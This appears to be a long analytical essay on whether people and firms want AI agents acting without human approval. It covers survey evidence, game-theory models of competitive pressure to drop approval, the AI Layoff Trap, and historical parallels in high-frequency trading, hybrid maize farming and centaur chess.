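In an October 2026 survey of 2,000 UK adults by the polling company Censuswide, 84% said they would give AI agents moderate control at most (InternetUA, *84% британців не готові передавати ШІ-агентам значний контроль*, 2026). This headline figure sounds more hostile than it is, because it includes people who would give agents moderate control. *Brits still aren't comfortable handing over too much control to AI* (Cawley, 2026) also covered the survey. InternetUA's summary, which is in Ukrainian, doesn't name the client who paid for the survey.

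That 84% combines three answers. About 34% would give an agent no control at all, 27% would prefer that it prepare actions and wait for approval, and 23% would let it do routine tasks by itself but ask before more important ones. The headline figure includes this last group among people unwilling to hand over significant control, even though they would delegate routine work.

In the November 2026 European study, people were comfortable with AI advice but not with an agent controlling their money (Sandle, 2026, *Consumers want AI to help them shop*). According to a Taiwanese report, 蕃新聞's *歐洲最新調查：近七成消費者拒絕AI代客結帳* (2026), the study surveyed 4,050 adults in nine countries who had a financial account and had applied for a financial product in the past year. Of those surveyed, 65% welcomed AI help with finding product information or filling in forms, but 69% would not accept AI paying for them.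 The study came from Signicat, a Norwegian digital identity company that sells something close to what the study recommends, a system for shopping platforms that links agents to human identities.

Several other organisations have asked how much people would let AI do on its own. Hale (2026), in *Report claims most of us now trust a personal AI agent*, covers a survey by the consulting firm Accenture. EY's *UK embraces AI at scale* (2026) covers the 1,000 British consumers in the consultancy's 15-country survey. YouGov polled UK adults in December 2025, and Adobe surveyed consumers about AI agents and brands. PYMNTS's *Everyday Planning and Shopping Lead Consumer Shift to AI Assistants* draws on answers from 2,113 US adults. The table compares these results with those of Conjointly and Signicat.

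| Organisation behind the survey | Respondents | What they would accept | Share | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conjointly, market research | Australian adults | An agent making a purchase without approval | 7% | Laguilles |
| Accenture, consulting | Consumers | An agent completing transactions without approval | About 10% | Hale |
| EY, consulting | UK consumers | Fully autonomous AI | 14% | EY |
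| YouGov, polling | UK adults | AI making decisions or taking actions | 18% | YouGov |
| Signicat, digital identity | European account holders | AI handling low-value purchases | 19% | 蕃新聞 |
| PYMNTS, business news | US adults | An assistant managing certain personal tasks independently | About 30% | PYMNTS |
| Adobe, software | Consumers | A specialised agent handling specific financial tasks without oversight | 83% | Adobe |

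Adobe's 83% is hard to reconcile with the other figures. The question's wording probably raised it, because "specialised" suggests competence and "specific" suggests limits. Adobe also sells marketing software to businesses, so it has an interest in showing that those businesses' customers are ready for agents. Other sponsors can have the opposite interest, since a company that sells fraud protection benefits when people seem worried. YouGov has a less obvious stake in the answer, and 72% of the people it polled would not trust AI to act for them without approval.

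A single survey can also support opposite headlines. In Accenture's survey, 74% of respondents trusted a personal agent more than their best friend, but only about one in ten would let it complete a transaction without approval. *Three-quarters of UK adults would let AI handle financial tasks* (Ingham, 2026) reports a survey by the research company Attest in which few people were willing to let an AI move their savings or trade their investments.

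Survey respondents don't agree on what an agent is. *US consumers embrace AI agents but fear money risk* (Bacudo, 2026) reports that 68% of 2,026 US adults told SEON, a fraud-prevention company, that they use an AI agent for a personal task at least once a week. Yet only 32% of Conjointly's American sample would consider using a personal agent. Many of SEON's respondents were probably thinking of chatbots. Questions that describe an action, such as paying without approval, are therefore more useful than questions about "agents".

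Reported behaviour is closer to the low answers. In a survey published in March, EY (2026) found that 10% of respondents had used an agent to buy products for them, and 11% let AI refill shopping carts or manage banking tasks automatically. Telsyte's *Four in five AI users now engage monthly* gives a higher figure for Australia, where 27% of AI users had let AI complete tasks for them. That figure excludes people who don't use AI and includes product comparisons, which many people would consider advice.

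### What do companies allow?

Companies appear to grant agents more autonomy than consumers do. In a survey on trust in agents by EY and Oxford Economics, 41% of organisations let AI agents make or approve major business decisions. If that is accurate, it counts against Drexler's expectation that people would keep strategic decisions for themselves.

The 41% describes organisations that already use agents, not companies in general. In the same survey, 99% of organisations reported at least one agent problem or near miss in the past year that required someone to intervene or put it right, so nearly all of them must have been using agents already. The figure also doesn't show how many decisions the agents made. A bank that lets an agent approve one type of loan could count the same as a firm that lets agents make most of its purchasing decisions. EY, which advises companies on controlling AI,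 has a commercial reason to draw attention to both numbers.

The 41% is compatible with Anthropic's finding that a human was apparently involved in 73% of tool calls, because a company can let an agent make one important decision a week and still have people supervise thousands of its smaller actions. Neither source reports how often an agent makes a major decision that nobody reviews.

Personal agents also need businesses that will deal with them. Laguilles reports that of 359 Australians who own or work at consumer-facing businesses, 34% would consider joining a personal agent as a provider and 35% would not. In the United States, 48% would consider it.

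### Do people dislike autonomy, or unreliable agents?

Someone who won't let an AI agent buy a flight may want to stay in control however good agents become, or may just not trust current agents to get details like the date right.

Some evidence suggests that people limit agents' autonomy because agents are unreliable. In Signicat's survey, 19% would trust AI with a low-value purchase but only 8% with a high-value one, as 蕃新聞 reports. People who objected to delegation itself would presumably refuse both, so the drop suggests that some respondents are considering how much a mistake could cost. Similarly, according to Anthropic, people most often interrupt Claude Code to supply missing context or corrections (32% of interruptions) or because it is slow, stuck or doing too much (17%). In only 7% of interruptions did they want to take the next step themselves. Interruptions probably undercount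 people who prefer to stay in charge, since they may approve each action instead.

The same explanation fits the concentration of agents in software, where work is easy to check. But programmers also built these tools and tried them first. Agents could become common in law or medicine once work there is easier to check, or lawyers and doctors may want them less than programmers do.

Unreliability is a weaker explanation for other answers. Adding an item to a shopping list is easy for current AI, and a mistake does almost no harm, yet three-quarters of Australians didn't choose it as something an agent could do unchecked. Many may see no point, since doing it themselves takes a few seconds. Negotiating a lower bill is harder for an agent, but it was the second most popular task, perhaps because it saves money and people dislike doing it. Low demand can therefore come from a lack of benefit,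 even when people don't feel strongly about control.

Programmers seem to want to keep some decisions for themselves. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval but only 3% of its requests to take individual actions. Users may reject plans because the plans are bad, but a plan also depends on what the user wants, which even better models can't fully infer. This matches the June data, in which people mostly chose the goal and left the steps to the agent.

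People may also worry about security when an agent acts for them. According to Bacudo, half of SEON's respondents were uncomfortable with an agent using their credit card to complete a purchase they had requested. These buyers had already decided what to get, so a worry about stolen card details explains their discomfort more naturally than a wish to make the decision themselves.

Price also affects people's willingness to use AI. In a March 2026 survey of 1,005 Australians by the media agency Atomic 212°, reported by the Australian marketing publication B&T, 63% said they would accept an AI-only service if it cost less than their current one, and most said they would consider switching for savings of 10% to 20%. This evidence is indirect, because an AI that serves a company's customers is different from an agent that acts on those customers' behalf. But it suggests that surveys that don't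 mention price overstate how firm people's reluctance is.

A survey can separate doubts about reliability from reluctance to delegate by asking people to assume that the agent works. *Future of Work with AI Agents* (2025) asked US workers how much they wanted AI to do a task, in a question that begins "If an AI can do this task for you completely". It also asked how much human agency they wanted in the task and how worried they would be about losing their job, since a worker might turn down a perfectly reliable agent to protect a salary. In *Will AI Agents Free Us From Meaningless Work?* (2026), 202 workers rated 171 tasks that they knew well, again with separate questions about automation and human agency. They also rated how pointless each task was, which let the study check whether workers mainly want to hand over pointless work. Consumer surveys could copy this approach, although people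 used to agents that fail may struggle to imagine one that never does.

Experiments would be more convincing. A company could give a randomly chosen half of its users a more reliable model, without telling anyone which model they had or changing the default settings, and wait several months. If those users turned off approval more often than the others, unreliability had been keeping people from doing so. A shopping service could also promise some customers a full refund for anything its agent bought by mistake, so that they would lose little beyond the time spent on a return. If most of those customers still insisted on approving every purchase, they probably would with a more accurate agent too.

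## How can competition spread a product that its users would rather not exist?

Usage figures mostly measure private demand, which competition can cause to differ from what people collectively prefer. An example with two hypothetical firms shows how this happens and why the remedy depends on the details.

### Two firms and one decision

Suppose two rival firms use AI agents to handle orders, and each must decide whether to keep human approval or drop it. The table shows their yearly profits in millions of dollars, with the first firm's profit first.

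| | Second firm keeps approval | Second firm drops approval |
|---|---|---|
| First firm keeps approval | 10, 10 | 5, 12 |
| First firm drops approval | 12, 5 | 7, 7 |

If only one of two competing firms stops requiring human approval of its AI agents' actions, it has lower costs and faster service, so it takes customers from its rival. When both firms stop, neither has an advantage. They lose most of the savings by cutting prices to compete, and both pay for more mistakes.

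Dropping approval is a dominant strategy, meaning it is each firm's best choice whatever its rival does. The first firm earns 12 instead of 10 if its rival keeps approval, and 7 instead of 5 if its rival drops it. The second firm faces the same choice, so both drop approval and each earns 3 less than if both had kept it. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma. It arises from an externality, since a firm that drops approval alone gains 2 and has no reason to count the 5 its rival loses. Promises to keep approval don't help, because a firm that believes its rival's promise earns more by breaking its own.

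Now suppose a firm earns only 9 if it drops approval while its rival keeps it, perhaps because insurers charge a lot to cover unsupervised agents while they are still unusual. It would earn 10 by keeping approval too. If the rival drops approval, the firm still earns 7 by dropping it and 5 by keeping it. Both firms keeping approval and both dropping it are now equilibria, meaning that neither firm gains by changing its choice alone. If both have dropped it, they are stuck in the worse equilibrium, which is called a coordination failure.

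In this version, a credible promise to keep approval is enough, because a firm that trusts its rival to keep approval wants to keep it too. But keeping approval has the higher expected profit only if the firm thinks its rival is more than two-thirds likely to do the same.

The two situations call for different policies. In the prisoner's dilemma, a government has to change the payoffs permanently. A charge of slightly more than 2 on dropping approval makes keeping it better for each firm, whatever its rival does. Neither firm would then pay the charge, but both would drop approval if the government abolished it. In the coordination failure, an industry standard that both firms trust can be enough. If both have already dropped approval, a temporary charge of the same size can get them to restore it. If a government mistakes a prisoner's dilemma for a coordination failure and relies on pledges,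 each firm will have an incentive to break its pledge.

Real firms also compete repeatedly. In the prisoner's dilemma, a firm that drops approval gains 2 this year but loses 3 in every later year if its rival retaliates permanently. It should therefore keep approval if it values next year's profit at 40% or more of this year's. The threat of retaliation could restrain two firms that can see each other's procedures, but it is much less likely to restrain hundreds that can't.

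The table also leaves out customers. If the firms lose because they pass their savings on as lower prices, customers gain. A price war looks like a prisoner's dilemma to the sellers, yet most countries ban agreements to avoid price wars. Such a dilemma among firms is therefore a reason to intervene only if firms, workers and people harmed by mistakes lose more than customers gain.

### Would people pay to remove a product they use?

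In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (American Economic Review, 2025), Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues looked for such a conflict among TikTok and Instagram users. They define a product market trap as a market in which many active users of a product would prefer that it did not exist.

The idea depends on what a user's situation is compared with. Most studies compare using a product with being the one person who gives it up. To find out whether people benefit from the product's existence, researchers have to compare using it with a world in which nobody has it. The two values are related by

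value of own access = value of the product's existence + harm to a non-user

where the harm is what a person without the product loses because others have it. If that harm is large enough, people will pay for access to something they wish would disappear.

The experiment gave US college students a financial reason to answer honestly. Each student first chose between keeping an account and deactivating it for four weeks for a stated sum (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2024, manuscript of the same paper). Further offers narrowed the lowest payment the student would accept to a $20 range. A computer would then randomly select one student at each university and draw an offer, which the student would receive only if their earlier answers showed they would accept it. Asking for more than the account was worth to them couldn't raise the payment, but could make the student miss a good offer.

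Students first valued their own account assuming everyone else stayed, then assuming the researchers had also asked all other participating students at their university to deactivate. Finally, they said what they would pay, or would need to be paid, for all participating students, including themselves, to deactivate. One randomly chosen student's answer would decide for the whole group, and the researchers would pay the others what they required. This large-scale version would go ahead only if two-thirds of the university's students signed up.

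In a policy brief, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2026), in *Product market traps in social media*, give the figures from the published paper.

| | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Average payment users required to leave alone | $55 | $47 |
| Average payment they required when others were asked to leave too | $39 | $37 |
| Average amount users would pay for everyone to leave | $24 | $6 |
| Users who would pay for everyone to leave | 60% | 46% |
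| Non-users who would pay for everyone to leave | 83% | 56% |

The average TikTok user therefore wanted $55 to leave while others stayed, but would have paid $24 for everyone to leave. The formula implies that being left out cost that user $79 over four weeks. The figure for Instagram is $53.

The second row suggests that the trap is closer to the prisoner's dilemma than to the coordination failure. About 70% of users still wanted payment to leave even when others were being asked to leave too, so a promise by their fellow students to quit would not have been enough for most of them. The test isn't perfect, because friends outside the university would have stayed on the platform.

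Navigation apps such as Google Maps showed no trap under the same design. Only 5% of respondents would prefer a world without them, compared with 57% for TikTok and 58% for Instagram. This makes it unlikely that students dislike popular apps in general or just like to say they do.

### How far do students on TikTok resemble owners of agents?

The participants were college students, who use social media heavily and may fear exclusion more than older adults do. They also chose to take part. According to the 2024 manuscript, only 57% of the active TikTok users and 46% of the active Instagram users the researchers approached agreed to join the deactivation study. Among the Instagram users, 57% of those who agreed said they would prefer a world without the platform, compared with 39% of those who refused. Self-selection probably exaggerates the average dislike, but doesn't explain all of it.

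Wanting a four-week break from TikTok is also different from wanting it not to exist. Although 60% of TikTok users would pay for the collective break, only 33% said they would rather live in a world without the platform, so some of the 60% may have wanted only a temporary break. On Instagram, 46% would pay for the break and 57% would prefer a world without the platform. The exact share of trapped users is therefore uncertain. Some of the researchers founded Nomo, a company that organises collective time away from social media.

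The bigger question is whether agents harm people who don't have them. Among people who stayed on a platform they wished didn't exist, the main reason given was fear of missing out, cited by 40% on TikTok and 76% on Instagram. An agent that files its owner's expenses is unlikely to make anyone else afraid of missing out, and nobody is worse off when a stranger's agent finds a cheaper kettle.

Contests are different. Suppose a hundred people are looking for work and each writes five applications by hand. If most of them get agents that send 500 each, employers may receive so many applications that they overlook the handwritten ones. The remaining applicants then have a good reason to get agents too. Since the number of jobs hasn't changed, all hundred may end up paying for agents and be no more likely to find work. Acemoglu's agents that refuse to compromise on price would cause a similar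 problem in negotiations.

Companies can also make life harder for non-users on purpose. Bursztyn and colleagues point out that TikTok hides comments from people without an account and X hides full threads. A seller of agents could do the same by making deals with airlines or ticket offices to reserve their best prices for customers who send an agent. Sales would then rise even if the agent didn't improve.

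The researchers' design could test this directly. Job seekers at one university would be a good group to start with, because a trap is more likely among them than among people who use agents to manage their calendars.

### The AI Layoff Trap

Firms can be trapped buyers too, like people who buy a product they wish didn't exist. In the AI Layoff Trap, a model the economists Falk and Tsoukalas proposed in 2026, firms replace workers with AI and so lose the customers they all depend on.

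The model has n identical firms in one sector. Each decides how many tasks to move from workers to AI. Automating a task saves the firm g, the difference between the wage and the cost of the AI. The displaced worker then has less to spend, so the sector loses demand worth

m = a(1 − r)w

where w is the wage, a is the share of pay that workers spend on the sector's products, and r is the share of lost pay that they recover from new jobs or benefits. All the firms share the lost demand equally, so the firm that automates bears only m/n. It gains from automating if g is greater than m/n. The firms gain as a group only if g is greater than m.

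Suppose ten firms split a sector's sales equally, and a task costs each of them $100 in wages or $60 with AI. Suppose also that displaced workers recover a quarter of their pay, and that workers spend 80% of their pay on the sector's products. Automating one task then saves a firm $40, but it cuts workers' income by $75 and the sector's sales by $60. The firm that automates loses only $6 of those sales, so it gains $34, while its nine rivals lose $54 between them. If all ten firms automate one task, each saves $40 but loses $60 in sales, which leaves it $20 worse off.

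A firm can't avoid the $54 that its rivals' automation costs it by holding back, so automating is a dominant strategy. A manager who has read the paper faces the same calculation. A monopolist would leave the task with a worker, because it would bear the full $60 cost itself. In this example, two firms are enough to create the trap.

In a fuller version of the model, AI becomes harder to integrate as a firm automates more tasks, so firms stop partway. They still automate too much. The excess, as a share of a firm's tasks, is m(1 − 1/n)/k, where n is the number of firms and k is how steeply integration costs rise. Because the excess grows with the number of firms, the model predicts worse problems in fragmented industries than among a few dominant technology companies.

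Better AI, meaning AI that produces more per task than a worker does, makes the excess larger. A firm that automates more than its rivals can then increase its output and take their customers. But all the firms do this, so their gains in market share cancel out, and total spending falls with workers' incomes. Cheaper AI leaves the excess unchanged because it increases what firms gain from automation both individually and as a group. Falk and Tsoukalas note that customers also get more for each dollar when output rises and prices fall, so a larger excess doesn't mean that people are worse off overall.

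Agreements not to automate tend to collapse. If seven of the ten firms in the example made a binding pact, each member would lose $18 because of the three outsiders, slightly less than the $20 it would lose if everyone automated. But each outsider would gain $22, so every member would prefer to be outside. If one left, the remaining six would lose $24 each and would do better to give up the pact. Firms also can't easily see how much their rivals have automated, and a firm that discovers cheating can't undo it.

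The table shows how several remedies perform in the model.

| Remedy | Excess automation | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Universal basic income | Unchanged | It adds the same spending however much firms automate |
| Tax on profits | Unchanged | It takes the same share of profit from either choice |
| Retraining for new jobs | Smaller | Displaced workers have more to spend |
| Company shares for workers | Smaller | Some of the savings return as spending |
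| Pact among some firms | Smaller | Members still ignore the losses of firms outside it |
| Tax on each automated task | None | A firm pays for the losses it causes its rivals |

In the example, the right tax is $54 per task. An automating firm would save $40 but pay $54 in tax and lose $6 in demand. It would bear the whole $20 loss itself, so it would keep the worker. If AI also produced more per task than people do, the tax would have to be higher to cancel the incentive to take rivals' customers.

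The model concerns jobs, so it applies to highly autonomous agents only indirectly. Approving an agent's orders is a task someone is paid to do, so a firm that drops approval saves that person's wage. But a firm could also cut jobs with tool AI, by having one person use it to do the work of five. The model therefore explains why firms might replace too many people, but not why they would give up control over the systems that replace them.

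### Do the model's assumptions hold?

The trap arises only if displaced workers lose income and don't recover it quickly. If new jobs paid them more than the old ones (r above 1), each firm would capture only part of the benefit, so firms would automate too little and the right policy would be a subsidy. Falk and Tsoukalas think r is below 1, because workers displaced in the past had large and lasting earnings losses. But that evidence covers only the workers who lost their jobs, and demand for a firm's products also depends on the people whose incomes rose.

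Recent figures don't show a collapse in workers' incomes. A May column in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) put US unemployment at 4.3% in March, with stable hourly earnings and strong demand for software engineers. But the Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026) found that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI fell by about 11% between November 2022 and June 2026. This decline could come before a wider one, but it is too small to reduce total spending much. Falk and Tsoukalas acknowledge that their mechanism needs faster and larger displacement than has happened so far.

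Falling prices are another possible objection to the Layoff Trap. *We don't need to just make up fantasy stories* responds to a related forecast, in which layoffs reduce spending and lead to more layoffs with "no natural brake". It argues that prices are the brake, because they fall as supply rises and people then buy more. This is a good objection to an endless spiral, but a weaker one to the Layoff Trap, which has no such spiral and already lets prices fall. Firms in the model are worse off because they share a smaller total of spending, even if each dollar buys more.

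Who receives the savings matters more. In the basic model, owners spend none of their profits in the sector. The trap would disappear if they spent enough there, but in the example they would have to replace $60 of lost demand with only $40 of savings. *Automation, Income Incidence, and Capital Accumulation in Incomplete Markets* (Bayraktar, 2026) studies a whole economy in which prices adjust and households can own part of the gains. In its model, automation lowers consumption when ownership is concentrated, workers struggle to move into skilled jobs and old equipment becomes obsolete quickly. It raises consumption when productivity gains are larger and more households share in them. A rough comparison with US data puts the current economy near the boundary between these outcomes. The paper compares long-run outcomes and doesn't test whether firms automate more than is efficient, so its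 result weakens the assumption of falling demand but doesn't refute the trap.

Firms may also lose something themselves when they remove people, such as the knowledge of how to do the work. *The Capability Transfer (2026)* adds this loss to the model. If all firms are alike, the loss doesn't change how much they automate or what the right tax is. A firm bears the loss of knowledge it causes, unlike the loss of demand, so a well-run firm has a reason to keep some people.

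Banerjee and Wang (2026) pose the most direct challenge in *The Reverse Big Push*. They assume that a firm earns more from each additional customer with human staff than with AI, for example because staff tailor the service or check the work. But a firm has to pay its staff even when business is slow, whereas a firm that rents AI pays only for what it uses. Keeping staff is therefore worthwhile only in a large market, and the market is large only if enough other firms are paying wages.

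The result depends on how much of a team AI would replace. In the central illustration, firms keep their teams if AI would replace less than about 36% of a team. Between about 36% and 39%, either choice is stable if most firms make it, and temporary support can bring workers back for good. Above about 39%, automating is each firm's best choice whatever the others do, as in the Layoff Trap. Only a permanent tax would then keep workers, though keeping them may not be better for the local economy.

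That middle range is narrow, and it shrinks to about one percentage point when wages adjust more. Its position is also very uncertain, since it starts at about 19% with weaker links between wages and local demand and a smaller advantage for human staff, and ends at 63% when both are stronger. Banerjee and Wang chose these numbers to illustrate the model rather than estimating them. A government would find it very hard to know whether an industry needed a few years of support or a permanent tax.

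In the middle range, firms may automate because they expect others to. When conditions keep changing and firms can adjust very quickly, they settle on automation if keeping a team pays only when more than half the firms keep theirs. Similarly, each of the two firms with two stable outcomes will keep approval only if it is more than two-thirds sure that its rival will too, so uncertainty favours dropping approval.

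Some critics accept the mechanism but think a tax is too weak a response. The newsletter Unpopular Front connects the Layoff Trap to Marx's idea that competition coerces firms, and to the economist James Crotty, who described firms investing because they feared the consequences of rivals investing first. It calls for society to coordinate investment instead. The comparison with Crotty is useful because it covers firms that doubt a technology works but are afraid to wait. The case against the tax is less convincing, since taxing each automated task is itself a way of coordinating investment. The tax's practical problems are that officials have to measure automation and that firms may move it abroad.

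### When competition doesn't spread agents

Competition can't force a firm to drop approval if doing so gains it very little. In the two-firm example, lowering a firm's profit from 12 to 9 when it alone dropped approval was enough to make it stable for both firms to keep it. If each firm also earned 4 instead of 7 when both dropped approval, each would do better by keeping it whatever the other did. Such profits are plausible where mistakes are expensive and the owner pays for them, as in the break-even rule, or where customers rarely switch. A city's only water company has no rival to take its customers, although it may still want to drop approval to save on wages.

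An enforceable agreement also removes the pressure. Someone has to be able to check whether firms still require human approval, and to penalize those that don't by more than they gain from dropping it. Rival firms usually can't do this, but a tax authority can demand payroll and purchasing records, and a licensing body can inspect an agent's logs. The agreement also has to cover the major competitors, or customers will move to those outside it.

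Customers may pay more for human involvement, but some firms may still drop it. Suppose some customers value approval enough that the only firm to keep it earns 8 instead of 5, while the only firm to drop it still earns 12. If its rival drops approval, a firm earns 8 by keeping it and 7 by dropping it. If its rival keeps approval, the firm earns 10 by keeping it and 12 by dropping it. The stable outcome is one firm of each kind, so the market divides between a supervised service and a cheaper autonomous one. Both firms keep approval only if a firm that drops it alone would earn less than 10.

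Customers must be able to tell the two services apart, and enough of them must pay the difference. The Australian survey on AI-only services suggests that many people would give up human service for a modest saving, so a firm that charged much more for human approval would probably lose most of its customers.

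## When has competition forced people to adopt a technology?

Stock traders, farmers and chess players have all had to decide whether to match rivals who had better technology. Most did, but who benefited varied from case to case, and some cases left more room for human control than others.

### Trading faster than anyone can approve

Until the early 2000s, people on trading floors and at desks handled most financial trades. Almost all major markets are now electronic, and *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"* (Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill, 2021) describes firms that compete over millionths of a second. A person needs roughly a fifth of a second to react, so nobody can approve these trades one at a time.

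Many of the fastest trades exploit prices that are briefly out of date. Suppose the price of a contract tied to the S&P 500 share index rises in Chicago. Funds that track the index should cost more too, but for an instant, offers to sell them at the old price are still open on other exchanges. Fast firms race to buy at the old price, while the firms that made the offers race to cancel them. Buying at the old price is what economists call latency arbitrage, or sniping to traders.

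In 2015 the economists Eric Budish, Peter Cramton and John Shim explained why the race does not end by itself. Exchanges process orders one at a time, in the order they arrive. Even if ten firms with identical equipment see the same news at once, one order goes first and takes the profit. A small speed advantage is therefore worth money however fast everyone already is. They studied trading on price gaps between S&P 500 futures and a fund that tracks the index. They found that competition cut the typical gap's duration from 97 milliseconds in 2005 to 7 milliseconds in 2011, but the profit from each gap hardly changed. They estimated that this trade alone was worth about $75 million a year.

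Trading firms spend heavily to keep up with competitors. *The Need for (Trading) Speed* (Romero, 2015) gives the example of a private $300 million project in 2010, a cable between Chicago and New York that cut the round trip for data from 16 milliseconds to 13. Within a few years, microwave links were faster than the cable.

Measuring the whole race was difficult because ordinary market data show only the winners. Aquilina and colleagues obtained the London Stock Exchange's records of every message about the 350 largest British shares over nine weeks in 2015, including failed attempts to buy or cancel. NBER's *The Race to Exploit Stock Price Differences between Exchanges* counts 2.2 billion messages. The researchers found 537 races a day for the average share in the FTSE 100, the index of the largest companies, or about one a minute. The winner most often beat the next firm by 5 to 10 microseconds.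 The average race was worth only about £2, but races made up 22% of trading volume in these shares.

Firms that were slower, or that chose not to race, lost money to faster ones. The six most active firms won 82% of the races. They did about 80% of the sniping but had posted only 42% of the offers that got sniped, so much of their profit came from everyone else. Ordinary investors pay too, because firms that expect sniping offer worse prices to cover their losses. Aquilina and colleagues estimate the cost at 0.5 basis points, which is 50p on a £10,000 trade, and about $5 billion a year across the world's stock markets. The global figure is an extrapolation, and the British data are more than ten years old.

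Investors gained from the move to electronic trading, which made trading much cheaper. But most of the savings seem to have come by the mid-2000s, before firms were competing over microseconds. Much of the later spending on speed mainly affected which firm got the profit.

No one has surveyed trading firms on whether they would prefer a slower market. The firms that gain most from speed have little reason to want one, and the head of a lobby group for high-frequency traders called widespread latency arbitrage "a myth". Smaller firms that must buy fast equipment just to cancel their own offers in time are better examples of reluctant buyers.

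#### Why have exchanges not stopped the race?

Budish, Cramton and Shim proposed frequent batch auctions, in which an exchange would collect orders for a short interval, such as a tenth of a second, and fill them together at a single price. If one firm were a tenth of a millisecond faster than its rivals, its speed would matter only when news arrived in the last tenth of a millisecond, or about one time in a thousand. The rest of the time, several firms would see the news before the auction closed and would have to outbid each other, so the profit would go to the seller. Trading programs could still act without human approval, but they would compete on price. Aquilina and colleagues estimate that ending latency arbitrage would cut what investors pay to trade immediately by 17%.

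Exchanges have been slow to adopt batch auctions, partly because they make money from the race for speed. They rent space for traders' computers next to their own and sell faster data feeds, both of which would be worth less if they switched. An exchange that switched alone might attract investors, but its rivals could copy the design, and then none of them could charge much for speed.

Regulators haven't forced the change either. Aquilina and colleagues note that many regulators have investigated high-frequency trading without broadly agreeing on what to do. Several exchanges have proposed a milder remedy, the speed bump, which delays some or all incoming orders by a fraction of a second. In 2016 the US Securities and Exchange Commission approved IEX, an exchange with a speed bump, but in 2020 it rejected a different design from the exchange operator Cboe.

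### The treadmill in farming

The agricultural economist Willard Cochrane described a similar race among farmers, the "treadmill," in 1958. Farmers who adopt a cheaper method early earn extra profit because the crop's price hasn't fallen yet. As others follow, output rises and the price drops. Farmers still using the old method then have to adopt the new one, accept a lower income or leave farming. The international assessment of agriculture hosted by Weltagrarbericht lists the treadmill among the well-documented patterns in how farm technology spreads.

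Suppose maize costs $4 a bushel to grow and sells for $4.50, and a new seed lowers the cost to $3.50. The first farmer to plant it earns $1 a bushel instead of 50 cents. Once most farmers use it, the price falls to $3.80, so farmers who plant it earn 30 cents and anyone still planting the old seed loses 20 cents. Planting the new seed is a dominant strategy, like dropping approval in the previous section's two-firm example, yet every farmer ends up earning less per bushel than before.

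The best-known example is hybrid maize in Iowa. In the 1930s it yielded about 20% more than the seed that farmers saved from their own harvest, and it coped better with drought. But farmers had to buy new seed every year, because seed saved from a hybrid crop yields less. The sociologists Bryce Ryan and Neal Gross interviewed 259 farmers in two Iowa communities for a study published in 1943. About 10% had adopted the hybrid by 1933, 40% by 1936, and all but two farmers by 1941.

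Those numbers don't prove that competition forced anyone. A 20% larger harvest is a good reason to buy seed even for a farmer with no rivals, and the early adopters plainly wanted it. Competitive pressure comes later, through falling prices, and is harder to isolate. The US government began supporting farm prices in 1933, which hid some of the effect at the time, but the long-term fall is large. A bushel of American maize sold for about 60 cents in 1940, or around $14 in today's money, and recent prices have been closer to $4. The number of US farms fell from 6.8 million in 1935 to 1.9 million in 2022. Hybrid seed was only one cause of these changes, along with fertiliser, tractors and better-paid jobs in cities.

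Consumers gained from this race far more clearly than investors gained from sniping. In the example, farmers lose 20 cents a bushel but buyers save 70 cents. Farmers might well vote to ban the seed on every farm but, as with a ban on price wars, buyers would lose more than farmers gained.

### How long did a human help a chess computer?

Chess offers a longer record of what happens when a person stays in charge of a stronger machine. Some events let people consult chess programs, called engines, during a game, and players call the team of person and engine a centaur. History of Information's *The First "Advanced" or "Freestyle" or "Centaur" Human & Computer Chess Event* dates the first such event to June 1998, when Garry Kasparov played Veselin Topalov in León, Spain.

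A review of chess research, *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?* (2026), distinguishes a human-engine team that beats the human alone from one that also beats the engine alone. Only the second result is a reason to keep the human once the engine is available.

#### From clear advantage to negligible difference

Teams seem to have met the higher standard at first. Eight "freestyle" tournaments between 2005 and 2008 let entrants use any help they liked, and *Modeling the Centaur* (Shoresh, 2024) reports that teams outperformed the best humans and the best machines. *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone*, by the computer scientist Kenneth Regan, compared the moves in 850 performances from those tournaments with those in about as many engine performances from the same years, using a later engine as the judge. Teams produced 85 of the 100 performances whose moves most often matched the judge's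 choices. But teams did slightly worse than the engines when the study measured how much each move weakened the player's position.

The most useful direct comparison comes from a 30-entrant online chess tournament in 2014. Nickel (2014), in *The Freestyle Battle 2014*, reports that after 18 of the 29 rounds, teams had won 24 games against engines playing alone, lost 13 and drawn 59. The teams had white, and so the first move, more often. Weighting both colours equally gives them a score of about 54%. That is a small advantage, and two equally strong sides would produce a split of wins at least as uneven as 24 to 13 about one time in ten. A private engine on powerful hardware scored evenly against the teams over 30 games. A team still won the event (The Week in Chess, *Intagrand wins the Freestyle Battle 2014*, 2014).

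Nickel, who directed the tournament, thought that people helped mainly by choosing strategies, comparing several engines and deciding which positions to analyse for longer. But they also slowed the team down, entered moves wrongly and misread the engines' output. In one game, a player with a winning attack traded his queen away because he trusted several engines that rated the position as a draw.

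By 2017 the advantage was hard to detect. In *$20,000 ICUC*, written after another tournament with a $20,000 prize fund, the pseudonymous player Ozymandias still thought a team played better than an engine alone, but called the gap between the top teams and the best engines "negligible". Another participant in the discussion warned that mouse slips and lost connections would decide results because the engines made so few errors. In *IC Ultimate Challenge Tour 2017*, Ozymandias put the draw rate at 89%.

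Correspondence chess gives people the best chance to contribute because they have days to think about each move. The International Correspondence Chess Federation (ICCF) allows engines, and its world championship finals have become very hard to win. The table combines records from the American league CCLA with the latest result from Tani's *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner* (2025).

| World final | Years | Games drawn |
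|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1950–53 | 26% |
| 22nd | 2007–10 | 59% |
| 25th | 2009–13 | 75% |
| 29th | 2015–18 | 90% |
| 30th | 2017–19 | 93% |
| 32nd | 2020–22 | 88% |
| 33rd | 2022–25 | 93% |

Three wins and 13 draws were enough for first place in the 29th final, according to ICCF's *World Championship 29 Final*. In the 33rd, the only ten wins came after one of the players died, and ten people shared the title. The slightly lower draw rate in the 32nd is misleading, because one player lost 13 of his 16 games.

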